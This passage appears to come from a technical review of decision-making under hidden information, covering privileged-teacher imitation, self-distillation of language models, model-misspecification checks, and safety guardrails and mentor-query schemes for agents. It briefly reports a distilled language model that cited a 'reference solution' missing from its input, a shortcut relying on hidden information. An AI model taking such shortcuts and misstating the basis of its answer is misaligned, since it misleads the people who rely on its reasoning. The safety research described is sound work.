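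At the wall, the same procedure trains the vehicle to guess a side, which still returns −45 on average in the one-shot setting. More rounds of training wouldn't change this, because the training data contain no examples of looking.

Poddar and colleagues acknowledge that the learner can't reduce its uncertainty when the necessary information is available only through actions the experts never take. They suggest training a residual policy on top of the learner to find such actions, much as BRPO learned when to use its sensor. They also warn that the learner may explore unsafely, and recommend explicit constraints and safety filters. The method also needs a strong expert, although adding noise to the expert's actions didn't lower performance in one test.

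Even when every attempt is harmless, posterior sampling isn't Bayes-optimal. Suppose the three doors have probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. A Bayes-optimal agent starts with the most likely door and needs 1.3 tries on average. Posterior sampling sometimes starts with one of the others and needs about 1.46. Both are still much better than guessing without memory, which takes 3 tries on average.

### Language models that see the answer during training

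The same gap appears when a language model learns from a copy of itself that has seen the answer. The model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token is an action, and the text so far is the history. In *on-policy self-distillation* (OPSD), the student reads a maths problem and writes an attempt. The teacher is the same model with a worked solution added to its input. At every token of the attempt, training moves the student's probabilities for the next token toward the teacher's. Unlike reinforcement learning from the final answer alone, this gives the student feedback on every token.

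Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, prove that the best student here is again an average, taken over the solutions that its own input leaves open. They also identify the loss that remains:

$$\sum_{\phi}b_h(\phi)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\phi}\,\|\,\bar\pi)=I(A;\phi\mid h)$$

The left side is the term in the first derivation that the learner couldn't affect. The right side is the *conditional mutual information*, which measures how much the teacher's next action A reveals about the hidden context φ to someone who already knows h. At the wall, an observer who saw the expert turn would know where the gap is, so the unavoidable loss is 1 bit at a 50:50 belief. It falls to 0.47 bits at 90:10, and to zero when the experts all act alike.

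This quantity measures how badly the student must fail at imitation, which can differ from how much return it loses. In the wall example, it would still be 1 bit if a crash subtracted 1 point instead of 100. Worked solutions also differ from a hidden gap, because a sufficiently capable student could derive the solution from the problem and would then no longer be missing the information.

Hossain and colleagues measured the teacher's advantage by cutting off student attempts partway and letting the model continue with or without the solution. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the solution raised the success rate from 37% to 77% on attempts that had originally failed, but only from 95% to 99% on those that had originally succeeded. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the gain on failed attempts was smaller, from 50% to 67%. Yet about 70% of the attempts used for training never reached a correct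 answer, mostly because they hit the length limit first.

### When seeing the answer harms reasoning

A teacher that knows the answer has no reason to hesitate or check its work. In their review of research up to August 2026, Robert and Qader describe how students trained by such a teacher learn to use fewer expressions such as "wait" and "maybe", which often come before a model reconsiders a step. For a student that doesn't know the answer, reconsidering serves much the same purpose as looking at the wall, but training on the teacher's probabilities makes the student less likely to do it.

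The effect of showing the teacher privileged information depends on the model. In experiments by Kaur and colleagues that the review covers, it lowered accuracy by up to 17% in relative terms for models trained to reason at length, but helped models trained to follow instructions. The amount of information also mattered. Full demonstrations gave the largest gains when answers had to be short, but the effect reversed as the length limit rose.

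Average accuracy can hide the harm. Nicolicioiu and colleagues found that self-distillation raised a model's success rate on a single attempt from 71.9% to 73.4%, but lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts from 83.6% to 78.5%. The model had become better at its usual solutions and lost some of the rarer ones. It still chose individual tokens more randomly than a model trained by reinforcement learning, so token-level randomness is a poor measure of how many different solutions a model can find.

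Robert and Qader conclude that privileged information helps only if the student could reconstruct it when working alone. Two controlled comparisons partly support this. In one, a weaker model learned from a stronger one and scored 63.0 when the teacher had no extra information, 59.5 when the teacher saw the final answer, and 71.3 when the teacher saw hints about the steps. In the other, showing the teacher a critique that kept the student's correct steps and rewrote only the wrong ones beat showing it the full reference solution by 5.27 points. No comparison has tested all these kinds of information on the same models in pure self-distillation.

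### Making the teacher easier to follow

Hints and corrected steps make the teacher's choices depend less on facts that the student can't see. Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Absolute Imitation*, does this by combining two teachers. One sees the first half of the solution and the other sees all of it. The student's target is

$$\log q_{\lambda}=\log q_{\text{half}}+\lambda\,(\log q_{\text{full}}-\log q_{\text{half}})-C$$

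where C makes the probabilities sum to 1. With λ = 0 the student follows the half-informed teacher, and with λ = 1 it follows the fully informed one. Suppose there are two possible next tokens, one that begins a check and one that begins the final answer. The half-informed teacher gives each a probability of 0.5, while the fully informed teacher gives the answer 0.9. With λ = 0.6, the target for the answer is about 0.79.

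In tests with a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics, code, science and medicine, this method beat training on the full solution by 2.3 points on average. It also led to 21.7% fewer shortcuts that relied on hidden information. In one such shortcut, the output of a model trained on full solutions cited a "reference solution" that wasn't in the model's input.

Zhang also found that a teacher can fail even when given the solution. The teacher got the right answer at least once in four attempts on 90% of problems whose solutions had fewer than 128 tokens, but on only 9% of those with solutions of 768 to 1,024 tokens. Some of the benefit from the half-informed teacher may therefore come from avoiding unreliable advice rather than from closing the imitation gap.

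In OASIS, a method by Hossain and colleagues, the student writes eight attempts at each problem, and training uses only the shortest one with a correct answer. The teacher sees another of the student's attempts, usually one that didn't reach a correct answer, instead of a worked solution. The table gives the improvement over the untrained model, in percentage points averaged over three mathematics competitions. The last column comes from a separate comparison in which OPSD trained on four times as many problems.

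| Model size | OPSD | OASIS | OPSD with more training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 3.05 | 3.64 | Not tested |
| 4 billion | 1.98 | 3.84 | 3.74 |
| 8 billion | 0.14 | 3.19 | 2.16 |

Hossain and colleagues take the falling numbers in the first column as evidence that OPSD stops working as models grow. The last column makes this less convincing, because OPSD recovers most of the difference with more training. OASIS has the advantage of needing only final answers instead of worked solutions, but it has to generate far more text in training, with 43.5 million tokens at the smallest model size compared with 2.76 million for OPSD. Most of the scores come from single training runs, and a competition of this kind may have only 30 problems.

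Researchers also disagree about which attempts are worth training on. OASIS, by Hossain and colleagues, uses only successful attempts, where the student can follow the teacher most easily. Armandpour and colleagues found that a teacher's feedback helps mainly on attempts that are going wrong and is little more than noise on those already going well. But Hossain and colleagues compared accuracy after training, while Armandpour and colleagues estimated whether each piece of feedback pushed the student toward a correct answer. Feedback on a failing attempt may contain the most useful information and also be the hardest for the student to reproduce without the solution.

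## Checking the policy, and scenarios missing from the list

Designers can test any of these policies in simulation, where they know the true scenario in every run. An average over all the runs can hide serious failures. For example, if the gap is usually on the left, a vehicle that always goes left can do well on average even though it crashes every time the gap is on the right.

### A test procedure

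1. Run the policy many times in every scenario, and report the mean return and the number of failures for each one. Rare failures need many runs. A policy that crashes 1% of the time still has a 5% chance of getting through 300 runs without a crash. Spreading 1,000 runs over Lee and colleagues' 16 door patterns leaves about 62 for each, so a clean record in one pattern rules out only crash rates above about 5%.
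2. Run a simple hedging policy, such as always taking the detour, in the same scenarios. The experts' average return gives an upper limit, and the hedge gives a minimum that a useful policy should beat.
3. Record the belief and the action at every step. Count how often the policy gathers information while the belief is spread out, and check whether its next action depends on what it observed.
4. Change how often each scenario occurs and how accurate the sensors are, but leave the filter's assumptions as they were.

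The noisy camera example from the third section shows why the last step matters. The best policy there keeps taking readings until one side leads by three, and it returns about 5.2 if the camera is right 85% of the time. If the camera is right only 70% of the time, the same policy picks the wrong side in 7% of runs and returns −4.4. It does worse than the detour whenever the camera's accuracy is below about 77%.

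| Result | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| Low return in one scenario, even when the filter receives the true scenario | That scenario's expert is weak |
| Low return in one scenario, but a good one when the filter receives the true scenario | The filter confuses it with another scenario, or the policy commits too early |
| The detour beats the policy | The fusion rule or training objective ignores hedging actions |
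| The policy never looks at a 50:50 belief, although looking is worthwhile | It copies experts that have no reason to look |
| The policy looks, then acts the same way whatever it saw | It lacks memory, or the network ignores the belief |
| The policy keeps waiting or looking | It overrates delay, as QMDP does, or treats a poor sensor as a good one |
| Return falls sharply when the sensor gets slightly worse | The filter is overconfident about its sensor |
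| Return falls sharply when the scenario frequencies change | The policy relies on its initial belief instead of observations |

### When the true scenario is missing

These tests cover only the scenarios on the designer's list. Suppose the wall has no gap at all, but the filter knows only "left" and "right". The camera takes 20 readings as the vehicle approaches, and 12 of them indicate left. The filter assumes 85% accuracy, so each left reading multiplies the odds in favour of left by 0.85/0.15, and each right reading divides them by the same amount. Eight of each cancel, and four left readings remain:

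$$\left(\frac{0.85}{0.15}\right)^{12-8}\approx 1{,}031$$

The filter's belief in "left" is now about 99.9%. Under that belief, going left has an expected return of 9.9, but the vehicle will certainly crash.

Bayes' rule only compares the listed scenarios with each other. "Left" explains the readings about a thousand times better than "right", but it still explains them badly. If the gap were on the left, about 17 of the 20 readings should have indicated left. The probability of 12 or fewer is

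$$\sum_{k=0}^{12}\binom{20}{k}\,0.85^{k}\,0.15^{20-k}\approx 0.006$$

or about 0.6%. Under "right", 12 or more left readings would occur about five times in a million.

This calculation is a *predictive check*. *Simulations in Statistical Workflows* (2025) describes the general method, which is to simulate new data from the fitted model and see whether the real data would be very unlikely among them. The check can use any number that summarizes the data, such as the count of left readings or the length of the longest run of identical readings.

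Suppose the camera indicates left or right at random when both sides are blocked, and the vehicle stops whenever neither side gets more than 12 of the 20 readings. The vehicle then detects a solid wall 74% of the time and stops unnecessarily in 0.6% of runs that have a gap. With 40 readings and a similar false alarm rate, it would detect the wall about 98% of the time.

A policy that acts early may not collect enough readings for the check to work. At a solid wall, the first three readings agree a quarter of the time. In those cases, a vehicle that goes as soon as one side leads by three readings would crash without having seen anything unusual.

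### What a failed check means

The same 12 readings could also come from a camera that is right only 60% of the time, or from one whose errors tend to repeat. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) warns that a failed check may give little guidance on how to build a better model. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) says there is no general rule for choosing checks or for deciding when a failure requires changing the model. The vehicle can take the detour at the wall without knowing what caused the readings.

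A wrong belief can still pass a check, as *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) points out. One reason is that the check often uses the same data to fit the model and to judge it. According to *Prior-Posterior Derived-Predictive Consistency Checks for Post-Estimation Calculated Quantities of Interest (QOI-Check)* (2024), this makes the probabilities cluster around 0.5, so the check is too lenient. For example, if the filter estimated the camera's accuracy from these 20 readings, the estimate would be 60%. The probability of twelve or fewer left readings would then be 58%, so the check wouldn't reveal a problem.

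Adding the missing scenario works better, even with a low initial probability. If the filter starts with a 1% probability that both sides are blocked, the same readings raise that probability to about 35%. Going left then has an expected return of −28, so the vehicle takes the detour.

### Letting the filter doubt its own model

No designer can list every scenario. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) observes that belief-tracking methods estimate which hypothesis is correct but don't test whether any of them is. It proposes that a robot should also estimate how well its hypotheses explain what people do.

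At the wall, the filter could allow for the possibility that its camera readings are meaningless, with each equally likely to be left or right. If it gives this possibility a prior probability of 50%, the 20 readings raise that to 98%, and its belief in "left" is 51% instead of 99.9%.

Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, applied this idea to a small drone that flies around a walking person. Like Javdani and colleagues' joystick model, the drone's model assumes that people are mostly efficient, in this case when they walk to known goals:

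$$P(u\mid x,\beta)\propto e^{\beta Q(x,u)}$$

Here u is the person's next movement from position x, and Q is higher for movements that lead more directly to the goal. The model predicts an almost straight path when β is large and treats every movement as equally likely when β = 0. Fisac and colleagues treat β as the drone's confidence in the model, and the drone updates a belief over about ten values of it. If the person heads somewhere unexpected, low values become more probable and the predicted area widens, so the drone keeps further away.

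The tests used 48 recorded walks by 16 people, replayed in simulation. They compared a drone that updated β with one that kept β fixed at a high value and one that kept it fixed at a low value. In one test, people walked around a coffee spill that the drone didn't know about. The drone that updated β almost always kept a safe distance, while the others got closer to the person. It also reached its goal faster. When people walked to a goal that wasn't on the drone's list, all three drones kept similar distances, but the one that updated β was several seconds faster. The recorded people couldn't react to the drone, so the tests don't show how people and the drone would interact.

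*Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) extends the approach to learned models of human motion, widening their predictions when confidence is low. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) continues this work with faster computation.

### When disagreement is a useful warning

A seemingly easier way to get a warning is to check whether an ensemble's experts disagree, and to slow down or ask for help when they do. This works when the true scenario is on the list, the belief is still spread across several scenarios, and a wrong choice would be serious. In the wall example, the two experts choose opposite actions at a 50:50 belief, and the vehicle should stop and look.

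But experts can disagree harmlessly, as when one recommends passing a tree on the left and another on the right. And when the true scenario is missing from the list, disagreement weighted by the belief can be small even though the agent is in danger. It almost vanishes just before the crash, when the belief in one scenario reaches 99.9%. Unweighted disagreement is equally large at the wall in every run, so it can't distinguish a solid wall from one with a gap. A better measure is how much return the agent would lose by following the wrong expert, although this too covers only the listed scenarios.

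Disagreement between copies of a network is a different signal, because the copies differ in their training rather than in the scenario they assume. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) examined the 100 moments when its simulated car's ensemble was most uncertain. Of these, 83 occurred during interactions with other road users and 17 had no visible cause. Seven of the 100 involved collisions, and another 9 involved unsafe behaviour such as cutting into traffic. The signal therefore picks out difficult moments, but these counts don't show how many collisions happened without a warning.

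### An ensemble that couldn't detect hidden cars

*When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?* (Haklidir, 2026) tested whether disagreement could control how much a learner relies on a privileged teacher. The teacher sees all the nearby traffic, while the learner receives only its last three noisy observations, in which cars disappear at random. During training, a coefficient λ sets how strongly the learner must match the teacher's actions.

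Five small networks predict the learner's next observation. λ rises toward 0.5 when their predictions differ and falls toward 0.01 when they agree. This is meant to make the learner follow the teacher more closely in unfamiliar situations. Haklidir tested this in Highway-Env, a simple driving simulator, with each nearby car hidden 10%, 25% or 50% of the time. Training lasted 50,000 steps.

The networks' predictions soon agreed at all three levels. λ stayed noticeably above its minimum for only about 2,800 steps (5.6% of training) with half the cars hidden, and for about 1,500 steps at the two easier levels. A hidden car appears as a row of zeros both in the networks' input and in the observation they have to predict. All five networks can predict those zeros easily, so their predictions agree even though the car is hidden from all of them. Haklidir calls this *observability blindness*.

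The table gives the results with half the cars hidden, from three training runs per method. Variation is the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean.

| How λ is set | Mean return | Variation between runs | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls steadily from 0.5 to 0.01 | 116.5 | 8.9% | 103.3 |
| Fixed at 0.1 | 105.6 | 22.2% | 74.7 |
| Fixed at 0.01 | 96.2 | 29.8% | 55.6 |
| Follows disagreement | 89.2 | 13.3% | 72.5 |
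| No teacher, latest observation only | 75.2 | 16.8% | 61.7 |

A simple schedule did best, and it doesn't need an ensemble, which adds about 25% to the training time. But the ranking is uncertain. When Haklidir retrained the disagreement method in a separate experiment, with the same settings and random seed as one of these runs, its return was 134.0 instead of 98.8, a difference larger than the gap between first and fourth place in the table. The disagreement method had the highest return at the easier levels, but that result comes from a single training run.

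Haklidir reports collision rates only for λ fixed at 0.01. They rose from 17.8% when few cars were hidden to 26.7% when half were. The simulator also redraws which cars are hidden at every step, so even when half are hidden, a car has only a one-in-eight chance of being absent from all three observations. A pedestrian behind a parked van can stay hidden for much longer.

Haklidir suggests training the networks to predict the full traffic scene, including hidden cars, but hasn't tested this remedy. Training this way may not be enough, because networks trained to minimize squared error predict an average, and with enough data all five would learn the same average for a hidden car. Networks that predict a probability for each possibility would show the uncertainty even when they agree.

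### Limiting the probability of harm

Once a warning appears, the agent needs a rule for what to do. The simplest rule forbids any action whose probability of harm is above a limit ε:

$$\sum_{\phi}b(\phi)\,P(\text{harm}\mid\phi,a)\le\varepsilon$$

At a 95% belief in "left", going left has a 5% chance of a crash, so a 1% limit rules it out. If the vehicle can't look, it has to take the detour, which lowers its expected return from 4.5 to 2. With the noisy camera, a 1% limit doesn't lower the expected return, because a lead of three readings already raises the belief to 99.5%. A 0.1% limit requires a lead of four, and the extra looking lowers the expected return from 5.2 to 4.2.

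The limit guarantees a low rate of harm only if the belief is accurate. In the missing-scenario example, the filter puts the probability of a crash at 0.097%, so even the 0.1% limit allows the vehicle to go left. The agent should therefore run the predictive check before it relies on the limit.

The designer also has to decide whether the risk limit covers each action or the whole task. If each action has an independent 10% chance of harm, the chance of at least one harmful event in 25 actions is about 93%. Fisac and colleagues set a 1% limit for a whole flight path, but to save time, their planner estimates the path's risk as the highest collision probability at any single moment. Ten independent moments at 1% each would have a combined risk of about 10%. The real risks are not independent, and the drone replans continually, but they acknowledge that the approximation is optimistic.

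*Safe Driving in Occluded Environments* (2025) keeps the risk from hidden road users within a chosen tolerance and argues that avoiding every possible one may be infeasible or far too cautious.

### Assuming the worst and asking a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealized agent that doesn't need a definition of harm. The agent selects models of the world, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds β (unrelated to Fisac and colleagues' β). It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case return across those models. At the wall, with a 96% belief in "left" and β = 0.95, the agent keeps only "left" and goes left. With β = 0.99, it keeps both models and takes the detour.

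Such an agent rarely tries anything new, so it can hand a decision to a mentor, who may be a human or a policy known to be safe. At each step, it draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor from its beliefs, and calculates the return it would get by following that mentor. The more that return exceeds the agent's own worst-case return, the more likely the agent is to ask the mentor. It always asks if its worst-case return is zero, the lowest possible value in this setting.

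Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's expected return eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and that the probability of asking tends to zero. They also prove a safety result for any event E that has never happened before, if a computer can recognize E within the limits the designer sets for the agent's models. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time without the mentor is at least

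$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

Here w(μ) is the initial probability of the true model μ. The proof uses a second model that matches μ until E happens and gives zero reward from then on. The ratio c_E is the initial probability of this second model divided by that of μ. No observation before E can distinguish the two models, so with β close enough to 1, the agent probably keeps considering the second one. Causing E then has a worst-case return of zero, so the agent does something else or asks.

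The guarantee can require extreme pessimism. If w(μ) is 0.01 and c_E is 0.1, keeping the risk below 5% requires β to be at least 0.99995. Letting the mentor make all the decisions for a period can lower the required β by raising the probability of the true model. The agent is also as cautious about harmless novelties as it is about dangerous ones.

The proof assumes that the true model is on the agent's list. Cohen and Hutter make this plausible by including an enormous class of computable models, but this makes the calculations intractable. They also give no bound on how long the agent takes to match the mentor. In addition, the mentor must be able to avoid the catastrophe in question.

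### Bounding harm under the true theory

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) look for an upper bound on the probability of harm under the true theory, without knowing which theory that is. Their simplest result applies when observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution. They multiply each theory's current probability by the probability of harm it predicts, and pick the theory with the highest product. After enough data, the true probability of harm is no higher than that theory predicts, but the result doesn't specify how much data is enough.

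An agent's actions usually affect what it observes next, so Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound for that case. The agent ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps each theory whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. If α is below δ times the true theory's initial probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory always stays in the set. The highest probability of harm that any theory in the set predicts is then an upper bound on the real probability of harm.

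At the wall, where "left" and "right" each start at 50%, a 95% guarantee requires α below 0.025. With α = 0.02, the agent keeps "right" in the set until its probability falls below 2%, and won't go left before then. The guarantee again assumes that the true theory has a positive initial probability, so it doesn't apply if both sides are blocked and the list omits that possibility.

Bengio and colleagues tested the bounds in a game with ten possible actions and up to 25 turns. The agent earns a reward for each action, but a reward above a threshold causes an explosion that ends the game. One of 1,024 hidden settings determines the average rewards. They used each bound as a *guardrail*, a rule that blocks any action whose estimated harm is too high, and ran 10,000 games for each version.

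When α was close to zero, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. When α was close to 1, it blocked few actions and usually underestimated the risk of dangerous ones. In between, it performed much like an ordinary harm limit that averages over the belief, sometimes better and sometimes worse. With all the settings equally probable at the start, a 95% guarantee requires α below about 0.00005. Bengio and colleagues list limiting the guardrail's excess caution as an open problem, along with computing the beliefs efficiently.

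### Asking for help without a list of models

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) do not use a list of world models. Their agent never observes how risky an action was, and learns only by asking what a mentor would do. They assume that an action the mentor recommends in one situation is nearly as safe in similar situations.

Even then, they prove that safety is impossible in general without constant supervision. If the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor tends to zero, the agent is almost certain, in the worst case, to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided.

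The result improves if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. The algorithm learns to predict the mentor's choice, but asks whenever the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor chose the predicted action. Its added risk relative to the mentor and the share of steps on which it asks then both tend to zero. A vehicle facing a solid wall could therefore ask because the camera images look unfamiliar, even if nobody had listed that scenario.

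The number of questions may still be large. For situations described by n numbers, the proven limit over T steps grows roughly as

$$T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$$

Ignoring constants and logarithms, a million steps could require about 250,000 questions when n is 2 and about 720,000 when n is 10. These are upper limits, and a real agent might need far fewer. The agent also inherits the mentor's mistakes. Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes systems should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and if no such mentor exists, it may be better not to build the system.
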